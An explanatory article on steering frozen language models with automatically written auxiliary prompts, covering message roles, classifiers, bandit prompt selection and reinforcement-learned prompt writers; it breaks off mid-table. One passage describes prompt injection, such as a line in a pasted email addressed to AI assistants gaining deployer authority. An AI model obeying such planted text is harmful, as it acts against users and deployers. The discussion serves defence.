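# Steering language models with automatically written prompt instructions

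## What is an auxiliary prompt, and how does it reach the model?

An auxiliary prompt is an instruction that something other than the user adds to a language model's input to shape the reply. A company that runs a chatbot may want its replies to be short, formal, or gentle with people in distress. Often the company cannot change the model because it belongs to another firm, but it can change the model's input. Many companies write one set of instructions and send it with every conversation. Others use a second piece of software to examine each conversation and add a suitable instruction to the model's input.

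The software that writes the auxiliary prompt is called the prompt writer. It may be a simple rule, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) with a stock phrase for each category, or another language model. The model that answers the user is the target model, which research papers also call the frozen, black-box or student model.

### Weights and input

A language model computes how probable each possible next token is, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and computes again until the reply is complete. Write x for the user's message, s for the text that the deployer adds and y for the reply, with y₁ its first token, y₂ its second and so on. The probability of the whole reply is then a product:

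p(y | s, x) = p(y₁ | s, x) × p(y₂ | s, x, y₁) × p(y₃ | s, x, y₁, y₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Because s comes after the bar in every factor, an instruction can affect every word of a reply. But it only changes the probabilities of tokens. Chat systems usually draw tokens at random according to these probabilities, so the same s and x can produce a good reply one time and a poor one the next.

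The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its input. The weights are the billions of numbers that the developer set through training, and they stay the same for every user until someone retrains the model. The input changes with each request. Fine-tuning continues the training on example texts, adjusting the weights to make similar replies more likely. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores often come from a judge model, which is a language model or classifier that grades another model's replies. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both training-time control, whereas an auxiliary prompt leaves the weights unchanged.

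Changing only a model's input can measurably change its behavior. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where safety instructions precede the conversation, than through its programming interface without them. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it compared the same model under two inputs.

An auxiliary prompt can have the opposite of its intended effect. In *PREADD*, Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) put a sentence before the input telling OPT-6.7B, an older model not trained to follow instructions, not to write toxic text. Its average toxicity score rose from 0.152 to 0.200 on randomly chosen inputs, and from 0.375 to 0.441 on the most toxic ones. These numbers do not apply to today's chat models, which are trained to follow instructions. However, the formula is the same for both kinds of model, and nothing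 in it requires the model to obey s.

### Messages and roles

The input to a chat model has more structure than "s, then x". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the document in which the maker of ChatGPT sets out how its models should behave, describes the input as a list of messages. Each message carries a role that marks its source:

- system, for messages from OpenAI itself
- developer, for the firm that built the application
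- user, for the person typing
- assistant, for the model's own earlier replies
- tool, for the output of other programs

Software then converts the list into a single sequence of tokens. OpenAI's *harmony response format* includes sample code that does this with a list that includes a developer message containing the instruction "Always respond in riddles".

Most writers use "system prompt" to mean the deployer's instructions, which are placed before the conversation and meant to take precedence over the user's. In OpenAI's scheme, an outside firm's system prompt is sent in the developer role. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) illustrates the precedence with a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content and a user who asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi. The model should refuse, but whether it does depends on training. In the formula, s and x are both just text that the model conditions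 on, so developers have to train it to give one more weight than the other. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully match its specification.

*Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts found in program code, reports that 64% of them consist of two messages, and that 96% of those pairs are a system message followed by a user message. It interprets this as a sign that developers treat the system message as fixed configuration and the user message as the part that varies. Some models have no separate place for a system message, so the developer puts its text before the user's instruction, as *PORTS* (2026) describes, and only the wording distinguishes the two.

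Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that, by default, the application sends the entire conversation again with each request. The x in the formula is therefore everything exchanged so far, and the deployer's software can insert new text at every turn before passing it on.

### From conversation to reply

*PAGE* (Pacchiotti, Ballejos and Ale, 2025) breaks the process into four steps. First, a user supplies a text. One or more small auxiliary programs then process it and output labels or extracted facts. Next, a composer uses a template to merge that output with the original text. Finally, the target model answers the combined input, normally without retraining.

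One trial tested prompts for rewriting software requirements. A classifier sorted each draft requirement into one of five sentence patterns, and its label determined which two worked examples went into the prompt. The whole dataset held only 253 items, and the classifier labeled 82.35% of its 51 test items correctly. The other nine would have reached the target model with examples of the wrong pattern. Any prompt writer can fail in the same way, by misinterpreting the conversation and giving the target model a confidently worded instruction for a different situation.

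Now take a case where tone matters. An employee writes to an office writing assistant about a death in the family. The prompt writer examines the message, detects a bereavement and a request for workplace correspondence, and writes an instruction for this one message. The deployer's software assembles the following input:

| Part of the input | Where it comes from | Text |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The deployer, identical for all users | You help employees with everyday writing. Be friendly and brief. |
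| User message | The user | My father died on Sunday. Can you help me tell my manager I won't be in this week? |
| Auxiliary prompt | The prompt writer, for this message only | Acknowledge the loss in one sentence, keep a formal tone, make no jokes. |

With only the first two rows, "friendly and brief" might produce a draft that opens "Hi Sam, quick heads-up that I'm out this week!" With the third, the reply might begin "I am sorry to hear of your father's death", followed by a draft that opens "Dear Ms Shaw, I am writing to let you know that my father died on Sunday." (Both replies are invented.) A capable model could well write the second version without the auxiliary prompt, in which case the prompt adds only length.

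The instruction also does not specify whether the formal tone is for the letter or for the words addressed to the grieving user, who might find formality cold. The prompt writer could have made this clear by adding "in the letter".

### How real systems differ

People write most system prompts by hand, but *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, used a language model to write its prompts. Its template instructs the model to write a prompt that will make another model bring a chosen concept into its replies, even where the concept seems out of context. The template has a space for the concept but none for a user's message, so the prompt isn't tailored to any particular conversation. Some researchers also train the prompt-writing model on the replies that its prompts produce.

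A static prompt is the same for every input, while a per-input prompt is one that the prompt writer composes or picks for each input. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a French documentation page that gives the prompt in English, is a long example of a static prompt. Its instructions include using a warm tone and putting the person's wellbeing before the task when they are in distress. The model receives these instructions with every input, even a question about spreadsheets.

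A per-input prompt can be selected from existing text instead of newly written. In one version of their method, Pei and colleagues kept a bank of 1,000 sentences, and the software picked the one closest in meaning to the input. The sentences were toxic because the aim was to steer the model away from them. Anthropic's chat products combine the static and per-input approaches. In addition to the static prompt, Anthropic lists six named reminders, including one about ethics and one for long conversations, that it may send when a classifier fires or another condition is met.

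The text can go in the system prompt at the start of the input, but repeatedly changing it there wastes computation. Providers cache the unchanged beginning of a conversation to avoid processing it again, and Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that editing the system prompt discards the saved work for everything after it. The deployer can instead append a new system message after the user's latest one. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for a status update for a team channel, and the system message that follows states that the reader is on call and that the reply must stay under 50 words. The deployer can set such a message to expire when the next user message arrives.

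Whether an auxiliary prompt should still apply in later turns depends on the instruction. If the bereaved employee replies "make it shorter", an instruction to acknowledge the loss would make the model offer condolences again, so it should lapse, but the instruction not to joke should remain.

An instruction's position also affects its authority. Anthropic states that system instructions take priority over the user's when they conflict, and that later system messages take priority over earlier ones. The same words in the user's message count as the user's own. Even so, Anthropic appends its long-conversation reminder to the user's message, where a user could convincingly imitate it. In its published prompt, Anthropic therefore tells the model to be wary of tagged text there, and adds that genuine reminders never loosen the model's restrictions.

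A system message does not always work as the deployer expects. Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, so it advises deployers to state facts rather than write "ignore what the user said". It also warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may disregard a system message that comes directly after a tool's output, because their training against planted instructions can lead them to treat the message as untrusted.

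Users typically see only their own messages and the replies, and OpenAI notes that even developers who build on its models may not know that the company has inserted system messages. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) cites the finding that most platforms keep their system prompts private and instruct their models to conceal them. *Who Controls the Conversation?*, a study of users' views, warns that this secrecy may undermine their trust. In place of full disclosure, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* promises that the company will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

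Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models the company publishes one version of the prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and withholds the others. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule for ending conversations that he could not find in the published text. The model answered that further blocks follow the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on. A model's description of its own input is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic has disclosed.

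### Neighbouring methods

An output filter checks a reply after the target model has written it, and blocks or replaces it. In the bereavement case, a filter could stop a joke from reaching the user, but a filter that only blocks replies could not add a missing condolence.

Decoding control leaves the input as it is and alters the token probabilities while the model is generating. One such method is DExperts, which *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes: two extra models, one trained on desirable text and one on undesirable text, run at every step, and the method promotes the tokens that the first prefers to the second. Pei and colleagues do without extra models. They run the same model with and without an added text and multiply the difference in log-probability by a number α:

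adjusted log-probability = log p(next token | x) + α × [log p(next token | s, x) − log p(next token | x)]

Suppose that the auxiliary prompt raises the probability of "Dear" as the first word of the letter from 0.3 to 0.6, lowers "Hi" from 0.6 to 0.3, and leaves all other words at a combined 0.1. Setting α to 1 gives these prompted values, so it is equivalent to ordinary prompting. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, "Dear" rises to about 0.83 at α = 2 and falls to about 0.10 at α = −1. Pei and colleagues found that text tended to degenerate when α went above about 2.5 or below about −2.5. The method also requires the model's token probabilities at every step, which are awkward to get through some commercial interfaces.

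Activation steering edits the values that a model computes internally. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) derives the edit by comparing those values for inputs with and without an instruction. The edit can make a model keep to a required format or length even when the instruction is absent from the text. The deployer needs access to the model's internals to do this, but needs only the ability to send text to use an auxiliary prompt.

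An injected instruction, which the deployer's own software adds to the input, is also different from prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email. Both arrive as text in the model's input, but they differ in who wrote them and what authority they have. Under OpenAI's rules, quoted text and tool output have no authority unless a legitimate instruction grants it. Anthropic warns deployers never to paste outside material into a system message, because the model would then follow it as though the deployer had written it.

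A careless prompt writer can give an outsider's words the deployer's authority. Suppose the bereaved employee pastes in an email from the manager that contains a line addressed to AI assistants. If the prompt writer copies that line into the auxiliary prompt, the target model receives it as though it came from the deployer.

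## How can a separate component tell a model what is socially appropriate?

A static prompt such as "be friendly and brief" suits most messages to an office writing assistant, but not a message about a father's death. The deployer can add exceptions, but only for situations someone foresaw. A broad rule can also take effect where nobody wanted it, as happened in 2024 when Google's Gemini added racial diversity to pictures of historical groups that had none.

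A list of exceptions also has the problem that the same words can be kind from one person and rude from another. "You're so grown up now!" is pleasant from a grandparent to a grandchild but would be inappropriate from an employee to a boss. A prompt writer therefore has to identify the kind of situation and then find a norm that fits it.

### The same words in different relationships

Jurgens, Seth and colleagues (2023), in *Your spouse needs professional help*, measured how much the relationship between two people affects whether a message is appropriate. They paired messages with 49 relationships, from best friend and landlord to rival and divorcee. For each pairing, they asked annotators whether someone in that relationship would plausibly say the message under normal circumstances and, if so, whether the listener would feel offended or uncomfortable. A yes to the second question made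 the message inappropriate for that relationship. The first question removed pairings that are merely strange, such as a doctor asking a patient to cook a hamburger.

Most online comments are equally acceptable, or equally offensive, whoever says them, so the researchers looked for messages whose acceptability depended on the speaker. Four annotators wrote 401 messages inspired by controversial Reddit comments. The researchers then trained a classifier to search Reddit for comments whose acceptability seemed to vary, and two annotators labelled them. In all, five people made 12,236 judgments about 5,299 messages, and 4,647 of those judgments were "inappropriate".

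On a shared sample, the annotators' initial agreement about appropriateness was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they discussed what each message meant and revised their answers, it rose to 0.92. Jurgens and colleagues concluded that people who read a message the same way usually agree on whether it is appropriate. That is plausible, although annotators who have just discussed their disagreements are no longer independent judges. The conclusion also doesn't help a prompt writer much, because the prompt writer has to interpret the message without the discussion.

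The best classifier scored 0.70 on F1, a measure that combines two rates:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Annotators judged 67% of the messages the classifier flagged to be inappropriate (its precision), and the classifier caught 74% of all inappropriate messages (its recall). Random guessing scored 0.40. Perspective API, a toxicity scorer that rates the message without knowing the relationship, scored only 0.16 because it caught fewer than 10% of the inappropriate messages, most of which contained nothing that looks toxic by itself.

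The classifier did best on relationships with narrow norms, such as boss, student and doctor, and worst on friends and siblings, where an insult may be a joke. When the researchers removed all family relationships from the training data, it did poorly on family messages. It did much better on workplace relationships that were absent from its training data. The researchers suspect it had learned which topics suit which role, but little about power or closeness. If so, a prompt writer built on it would be more reliable in an office than in a companion app.

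To estimate how often relationships matter, the researchers ran the classifier on 47,801 lines of film dialogue, each labelled with the relationship between the speakers. About 19% of the lines it considered appropriate as spoken would have been inappropriate in another relationship. This figure is rough because it depends on the classifier's own labels, and the classifier tends to flag harmless messages. If a line counted when it failed in just one alternative relationship, as the wording suggests, even a low rate of false alarms would raise the estimate. Film dialogue also differs from what people type to a chatbot.

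None of the 49 relationships is between an assistant and its user. For the bereaved employee's letter, a prompt writer could use the norms for an employee addressing a boss. But for the assistant's own condolences, the prompt writer would have to pick the nearest human equivalent, and it isn't obvious whether that is a colleague, a friend or a stranger.

### Writing a rule for each conversation

A classifier can label a message as inappropriate, but a target model needs an instruction. *PROSOCIALDIALOG* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to generate one. It introduced a dataset built around rules of thumb, which are social norms stated in a single sentence, such as "It's wrong to pull a fire alarm when there's no fire."

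The researchers needed conversations in which one person says something objectionable and the other responds well. No large collection existed, and asking people to write abusive remarks could have harmed them, so GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, generated the objectionable remarks. Paid workers chose or wrote one or two rules of thumb for each exchange, then wrote a reply that steered the speaker towards those rules. They were instructed to show empathy and suggest a better course instead of scolding. The finished dataset contains 58,137 dialogues and 160,295 distinct rules of thumb.

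Three workers also labelled each of the objectionable speaker's turns by what it called for:

- casual, where the chatbot can simply carry on
- needs caution, where it should respond with a social norm in mind
- needs intervention, where a human should step in, as in a medical emergency

A single vote for intervention was enough to give a turn that label.

Kim and colleagues used this data to train Canary, a fairly small language model that reads a conversation and writes a label followed by one or more rules of thumb. For a casual conversation, it writes only the label. The best version assigned the right label 77% of the time. They kept Canary separate from the chatbot so that, when norms change, a developer can update Canary without retraining the chatbot.

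They then used Canary as a prompt writer for two models that it had not been trained with, GPT-3 and Instruct GPT-3, a version trained further to follow instructions. They took 600 test dialogues that Canary had labelled as something other than casual. Each model responded to every dialogue twice, once with a prompt that only introduced a conversation between Speaker 1 and Speaker 2, and once with the added statement that Speaker 2 "is trying to gently explain" Canary's rule of thumb.

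Human judges compared the replies in pairs and preferred the guided ones two to three times as often as the alternatives, both overall and on prosociality (how well a reply encouraged ethical behaviour). The guided replies were better or about equal on engagement, respect and coherence. With Canary's help, GPT-3 matched Instruct GPT-3 overall and beat it on prosociality, despite having had much less training.

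To check whether any sentence about gently explaining something would have had the same effect, the researchers gave GPT-3 irrelevant or random rules of thumb. Judges preferred the replies guided by Canary's rules 55.7% of the time and the others 28.4% of the time, so the content of the rule did matter. The experiment lacks a comparison with a good static prompt, such as "Speaker 2 is kind and encourages responsible behaviour", so it is unclear how much of the improvement required a new rule for each conversation.

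Judges also rated the guided replies as more prosocial, meaning that they better implied the other speaker should behave ethically. But the added sentence had told the model to explain an ethical rule, so the gain in the overall rating is more informative. That gain may not carry over to today's models, which have had far more training in handling such messages. GPT-3 had plenty of room to improve in 2022, when it condoned a user's failure to tell anyone about an overdose.

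Canary sometimes wrote irrelevant rules or flagged harmless conversations. Either mistake could be unpleasant for the user, because the added sentence would make the target model explain a social norm to someone who had done nothing wrong.

Canary's rules also concern the user's behaviour, while many deployers care mostly about the assistant's. The bereaved employee has broken no norm, so if Canary worked as intended, it would label the message casual and write no rule. The assistant would then have only the instruction to be "friendly and brief". A prompt writer for that case needs norms for the assistant, such as "you should acknowledge a death before discussing work".

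### Letting the user decide

Software can also show its suggestions to the user and let them accept or reject each one. *Can LLMs Recommend More Responsible Prompts?* (de Santana, Berger and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tool, which IBM has released as open source. It examines a draft prompt before the user sends it, then recommends up to five sentences to add and up to five to remove. An added sentence becomes part of the user's message, so it carries only the user's authority.

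The tool uses a library of more than 2,000 sentences, grouped by the social value each promotes or the kind of harm it represents. It converts every sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A similarity score near 1 means two sentences are close in meaning.

To suggest an addition, the tool compares the last sentence of the draft with the average embedding of each group of positive sentences. If the similarity to a group is above 0.3, it checks each sentence in that group and keeps those that score between 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose a draft ends by asking for code to rank loan applicants. A stored sentence about checking the data for bias might score 0.45, so the tool would suggest it. If the draft already ended with nearly the same advice, the score might be 0.8, and the tool would omit the suggestion as redundant. But since the tool compares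 only the last sentence, it could still repeat advice from earlier in the draft.

To find text to remove, the tool checks each sentence of the draft against the harmful groups and flags any sentence that scores above 0.5 against a stored harmful sentence. Much of the harmful material came from public collections of prompts that people wrote to attack language models.

The researchers tested the tool on 40 prompts, and three members of the team judged its recommendations. They compared the tool with three language models given only an instruction describing the task, and with two they had fine-tuned for it.

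| System | F1 for additions | F1 for removals |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's recommender | 0.591 | 0.500 |
| Granite 13B | 0.655 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.261 | 0.182 |
| Merlinite 7B | 0.311 | 0.000 |
| Merlinite 7B, fine-tuned | 0.933 | 0.000 |
| Granite 7B, fine-tuned | 0.933 | 0.160 |

The 0.933 is less impressive than it looks because De Santana and colleagues built the fine-tuning examples partly from the same 40 test prompts and from recommendations they had already judged correct. The fine-tuned models had effectively been trained on the answers. Even so, both fine-tuned models were poor at removals. Untuned Merlinite had 82% accuracy on removals but an F1 of zero. Most of the prompts needed nothing removed, so a model could be right most of the time without making a single correct removal.

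The recommender's main advantage is that it runs quickly and its suggestions are quick to read. It took about a twentieth of a second per request, and a person would need about seven seconds to read its suggestions. Llama 3's output would take nearly five minutes to read, because the model often ignored the task and wrote code. The researchers acknowledge that larger models might follow the instruction better.

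The judges rated the suggestions, but the test did not measure whether a target model gave better replies when users accepted them. The tool also relies on similarity of meaning, which is an unreliable guide to risk. For example, "How to make a cake" and "How to make a bomb" have close embeddings but need very different treatment.

### Choosing among prewritten prompts

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Frozen LLMs*, use the cake and the bomb to introduce this problem. Their method, CCLUB, selects one of 90 prewritten system prompts for each query and learns from the scores the replies receive. Language models wrote the prompts, which represent different strategies. One lists forbidden topics and tells the model to check each request against the list. Another tells it to answer sensitive questions with a warning. A third tells it to redirect dangerous requests to history or education.

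CCLUB is a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs it can learn only by trying them. Two automatic scorers provide the payoffs. One rates the reply's utility, or helpfulness, and the other its safety, each from 0 to 1. The deployer sets a weight w, also between 0 and 1, and the combined score is:

score = w × utility + (1 − w) × safety

Suppose that prompt A usually produces helpful but risky replies to a certain kind of query, while prompt B produces more cautious ones:

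| | Utility | Safety | Score at w = 0.8 | Score at w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Prompt B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

At w = 0.8, A wins with a score of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. At w = 0.2, B wins by 0.84 to 0.58. The two prompts tie at w = 4/7, or about 0.57. A deployer could choose a high w for creative writing and a low one for a children's service, and change w at any time without retraining.

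At w = 0.8, A's helpfulness makes up for a safety score of only 0.5. Zhang and colleagues use this weighted score in their experiments, but they also describe a stricter version that picks the most helpful prompt among those whose expected safety reaches a minimum. With a minimum of 0.8, A would be ineligible however helpful it was.

In practice CCLUB doesn't know the utility and safety values in advance, and has to estimate them. It handles each query as follows:

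1. It converts the query into an embedding of its meaning and adds numbers taken from inside a safety classifier. The safety numbers help to separate the cake from the bomb.
2. It assigns the query to the nearest of 50 groups, which it formed from earlier queries.
3. It finds the other groups whose past results it can use for this one.
4. It estimates each prompt's utility and safety from the pooled results, adds a bonus for uncertainty and picks the prompt with the highest weighted total.
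5. The target model replies, the scorers rate the reply, and CCLUB updates its estimates.

The uncertainty bonus makes CCLUB try prompts it has little data on. A prompt with an estimated score of 0.70 and a bonus of 0.15 beats one with a score of 0.80 and a bonus of 0.02. If the first prompt then performs badly, its estimate falls and CCLUB stops choosing it.

Sharing results between groups in step 3 is the new part. Learning about 90 prompts separately for 50 groups would take many queries, so pooling results saves time. But two groups can respond alike on helpfulness and differently on safety, so CCLUB keeps two networks of links between groups, one for utility and one for safety. Both networks start with every pair of groups linked. When the estimates for two groups differ by more than chance would explain, CCLUB permanently cuts their link in the relevant network. It pools results only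 through links that survive in both.

CCLUB pools results from all the groups in a connected set, so two groups that have lost their direct link can still share results through a third. A new kind of query starts with links to all existing groups, and CCLUB separates it only after enough bad or unusual results.

The method also starts by experimenting on users, picking prompts at random to gather data, although the same paper calls random exploration unacceptable where a mistake could cause serious harm. A deployer can reduce the risk by first training CCLUB on old conversations.

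The test used 6,000 queries from two safety datasets, about 58% of them harmless, and a target model, Qwen3-0.6B, that is tiny by current standards at 0.6 billion parameters. CCLUB's cumulative reward, the sum of its weighted scores, was 5.04% higher than that of Prototype LinUCB, which the researchers call their strongest baseline. Prototype LinUCB uses the same groups but never shares results between them. The 10.98% in the paper's abstract is the gain over a weaker method that doesn't group queries at all. Methods that learned a single prompt for all queries did no better than that weaker method, which is some evidence for adapting the prompt to the query.

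Even the 5.04% depends on which method CCLUB is compared with. Another comparison used a simple method that picked a prompt at random a tenth of the time and otherwise took the one that looked best. With 50 groups, it collected a reward of 2,620 over 5,000 queries, against 2,623 for CCLUB, a difference well within the margin of error. CCLUB did clearly better when both methods stopped learning and were tested on 500 queries. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.27 below that of the best available prompt for each query, which is still a large shortfall, compared with 0.31 for the simple method.

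### What the regret bound covers

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly CCLUB can do. Regret is the difference between the expected score of the best prompt in the pool and that of the prompt CCLUB chose, added up over all queries. In the example, choosing A at w = 0.2 costs 0.84 − 0.58 = 0.26. After T queries, the expected total is at most of the order of:

d / (p × γ² × λ) × log T + d × √(M × T) × log T

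Here d is the number of features that describe each prompt, M is the number of distinct clusters of query groups, and p is the share of queries in the rarest group. The term γ measures how different the clusters are, and λ measures how varied the prompts are. The expression grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per query shrinks towards zero as queries accumulate.

The proof requires that the pool of prompts stay fixed, that expected scores be a linear function of the prompts' features, and that queries arrive independently, with the same mix of groups over time. An attacker who adjusts each message after seeing the previous reply violates the independence assumption.

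The experiment seems to break another assumption. The researchers describe each prompt with 256 features but have only 90 prompts, and 90 points can't vary in 256 independent directions. With those features λ is zero, and the first part of the bound divides by λ. The second part is also too large to be useful at this scale. If the unstated constant is 1 and there is one cluster, it comes to more than 170,000 for 6,000 queries, but regret can't exceed 1 per query, or 6,000 in total. The formula would give a useful limit only after roughly 18 million queries.

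CCLUB can have low regret and still produce many harmful replies, because the bound compares it with the best prompt available, which may itself be bad. Suppose w is 0.8 and A is the best prompt in the pool. Choosing A every time gives a regret of zero, but if A's safety score of 0.5 were an accurate probability, about 500 of every 1,000 replies would be unsafe.

### Whose norms, and what the scorers miss

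Each of these systems relies on particular people's judgments about good behaviour. The annotators in the relationship study were its authors, who used their personal views and warn that people from other cultures may judge differently. The ProsocialDialog workers all lived in the United States or Canada. Of those who answered a survey, 73% were White, 62% leaned liberal and 62% had no religion.

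In one of their dialogues, a speaker wants to cut ties with a grandmother and an aunt who rejected the speaker after an abortion. The rules of thumb recommend reconciliation, and the reply says that family should be there for one another "no matter what". Many readers would think this bad advice. In a dataset it is one opinion among thousands, but a prompt writer that learned from it could turn it into an instruction, and the target model would have no way to detect that people disagree about it.

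IBM's tool is easier to adjust, since an organisation can edit the library of sentences and the user can reject any suggestion. CCLUB lets the deployer set a weight, w, but this only controls how much safety counts against helpfulness. The safety scorer determines what counts as safe, so two communities that disagree about which jokes are offensive would need different scorers, whatever the value of w. This is a serious gap in a method presented as a way to serve communities with different norms.

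Automatic scorers can also miss what makes a reply inappropriate. A scorer that looks for violence, fraud or insults is unlikely to penalize a message that announces a father's death with a breezy "Hi Sam, quick heads-up". The helpfulness scorer might detect the tone, but Zhang and colleagues warn that length and formatting can affect such scores.

Kim and colleagues encountered the opposite error when they trained a chatbot, Prost, on their dialogues and tested it on offensive Reddit comments. A version that wrote a rule of thumb before each reply disagreed with 38.7% of the comments, compared with 14.8% for a version that replied directly. But a classifier marked 19.3% of the first version's replies as offensive, compared with 6.0% of the second's. They suspect that the classifier misread objections as insults, because a reply that rejects a slur often repeats some of its words. If CCLUB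 used that classifier as its safety scorer, it would learn to avoid prompts that make the model object.

Even a better scorer, such as one built to detect the values a text expresses, would need information about who is speaking to whom. CCLUB's scorers receive only the query and the reply. If the employee asks for "a note saying I'm away this week" without mentioning that it is for a manager, neither scorer has enough information to determine whether "Hi Sam" is an appropriate greeting.

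## How can a prompt writer be trained on the replies it produces?

CCLUB learns from the scores that replies receive, but it can only choose among 90 existing prompts. If none of them suits a message about a death in the family, it cannot write a better one. Developers can instead use the same kind of score to train a language model as a prompt writer. The prompt writer produces an instruction, the target model uses it to reply, and a scorer rates the reply. The training software then adjusts the prompt writer's weights to make high-scoring instructions more likely. The target model's weights never change, so it can be another firm's commercial model.

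### Why the target model can stay closed

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting*, used this approach to steer ChatGPT and two older OpenAI models. Their prompt writer was T5, a small language model with at most 750 million parameters. It draws an instruction z for the user's message x, and the target model then draws a reply y from both:

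z ~ p_POL(z | x)

y ~ p_LLM(y | x, z)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from", and POL stands for policy, the usual reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. The instruction z has the same role as s in the earlier formula.

The aim is to raise the average score R(x, y). This might seem to require the target model's weights, since the score depends on its reply. But a standard result in reinforcement learning gives the direction in which to change the prompt writer's weights (the gradient) as:

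gradient of average score = average of [R(x, y) × gradient of log p_POL(z | x)]

The only gradient on the right-hand side is the prompt writer's. The developer can estimate the average by sampling instructions, sending them to the target model and scoring the replies, which requires only the ability to send and receive text.

Li and colleagues first used supervised training to teach the prompt writer to imitate examples. For news summaries, the examples were keywords from the article that also appeared in a human-written summary. For conversations about hotel and restaurant bookings, they were labels describing what the assistant should do next. The label "[hotel] [inform] choice type [request] area" means the target model should describe the available hotels and ask which area the user wants.

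These examples are only guesses about what helps the target model, so a second stage used reinforcement learning with this reward:

r(x, z) = R(x, y) − β × log [π(z | x) / p_POL(z | x)]

Here π is the prompt writer in training and p_POL is the version from the end of the first stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting from that version. If training makes an instruction 100 times more likely than it was under p_POL, the logarithm is about 4.6. With β at 0.01, its initial value in the booking experiment, the penalty subtracts 0.046 from the instruction's reward. The software raises β when the drift is too large and lowers it when the drift is small. The penalty helps keep the labels in a form that makes sense for a booking system.

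The booking experiment used MultiWOZ, a public collection of conversations. Li and colleagues trained the prompt writer on only 80 of them and tested it with ChatGPT on 1,000 others:

| | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 71.8 | 44.1 | 10.5 | 68.4 |
| With the prompt writer after supervised training | 76.6 | 66.5 | 11.2 | 82.8 |
| With the prompt writer after reinforcement learning | 90.9 | 82.2 | 10.2 | 96.7 |

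Inform is the percentage of conversations in which ChatGPT offered something that met the user's requirements, and success is the percentage in which it gave every detail the user asked for. BLEU measures how much ChatGPT's wording overlaps with that of a human-written reply. The combined score is the average of inform and success, plus BLEU. It rose by 28.3 points, a relative gain of 41.4% according to the paper's abstract.

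The reward in this experiment was a sentence-level version of BLEU, yet it was the only measure that did not improve. Li and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT kept its own style of wording, but that does not explain why rewarding word overlap made it so much better at completing bookings. Perhaps the labels could affect the overlap mainly by getting the right details into the reply. If so, the reward worked because it happened to encourage including those details, which was more useful than word overlap itself.

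Their evidence that instructions should vary with the input is weaker. On arithmetic problems, the trained prompt writer scored 84.0%, while 15 fixed phrases such as "Let's think step by step" scored between 42.8% and 81.6%. On a harder set of 254 algebra questions, the prompt writer scored 38.6% and the fixed phrase "First," scored 38.2%, a difference of one question.

### Imitating better prompts

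Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, trained a prompt writer without a reward. They gathered about 14,000 user messages, each with one reply that people or an AI system had preferred and one they had rejected. For each message, ChatGPT compared the two replies and rewrote the message to ask for whatever had made the preferred reply better. Cheng and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to turn the original messages into the rewritten ones.

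In comparisons judged by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to the rewritten messages won against its replies to the originals 22.0 percentage points more often than they lost. Most of this gain came from the preference data, since the margin was only 4.6 points when GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the messages itself without that data.

This prompt writer is trained only to imitate ChatGPT's rewrites, so it never learns whether its own lead to better replies. It also replaces the user's words instead of adding to them, so when a user asked for a summary of a passage, it tended to alter the passage as well as the request.

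### Three ways to give advice

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained prompt writers with reinforcement learning alone, so they needed no example instructions to imitate. Their prompt writers, which they call Advisor Models, are small open models that write advice in ordinary English. The researchers tried three designs:

- In the two-step design, the prompt writer reads the user's message and writes advice, and the target model replies to both.
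- In the three-step design, the target model writes a draft first. The prompt writer comments on the draft, and the target model revises it.
- In the multi-turn design, the target model carries out a long task, such as fixing a bug, and the prompt writer adds new advice every few actions.

In the three-step design, the prompt writer has an easier job because it can look for faults in a draft instead of anticipating them. For the bereaved employee, it could flag "Hi Sam, quick heads-up" in the draft. But the target model has to answer twice, so the user waits longer and the deployer pays more. Asawa and colleagues also considered letting the target model decide when to request advice, but found that strong models rarely did.

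### How one training update works

Asawa and colleagues trained their prompt writers with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each input, the prompt writer produces a group of alternative pieces of advice. The target model replies to each one, and each reply earns a reward r. As *Part I* (2025), an analysis of reinforcement learning for reasoning, explains, GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of its group:

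advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that the prompt writer produces four pieces of advice for the bereaved employee's message. A judge model gives a reply 1 if it acknowledges the death and the letter is formal, and 0 otherwise. (The advice and rewards are invented.)

| Advice | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Be warm and upbeat. | 0 | −1 |
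| Keep the reply under 30 words. | 0 | −1 |
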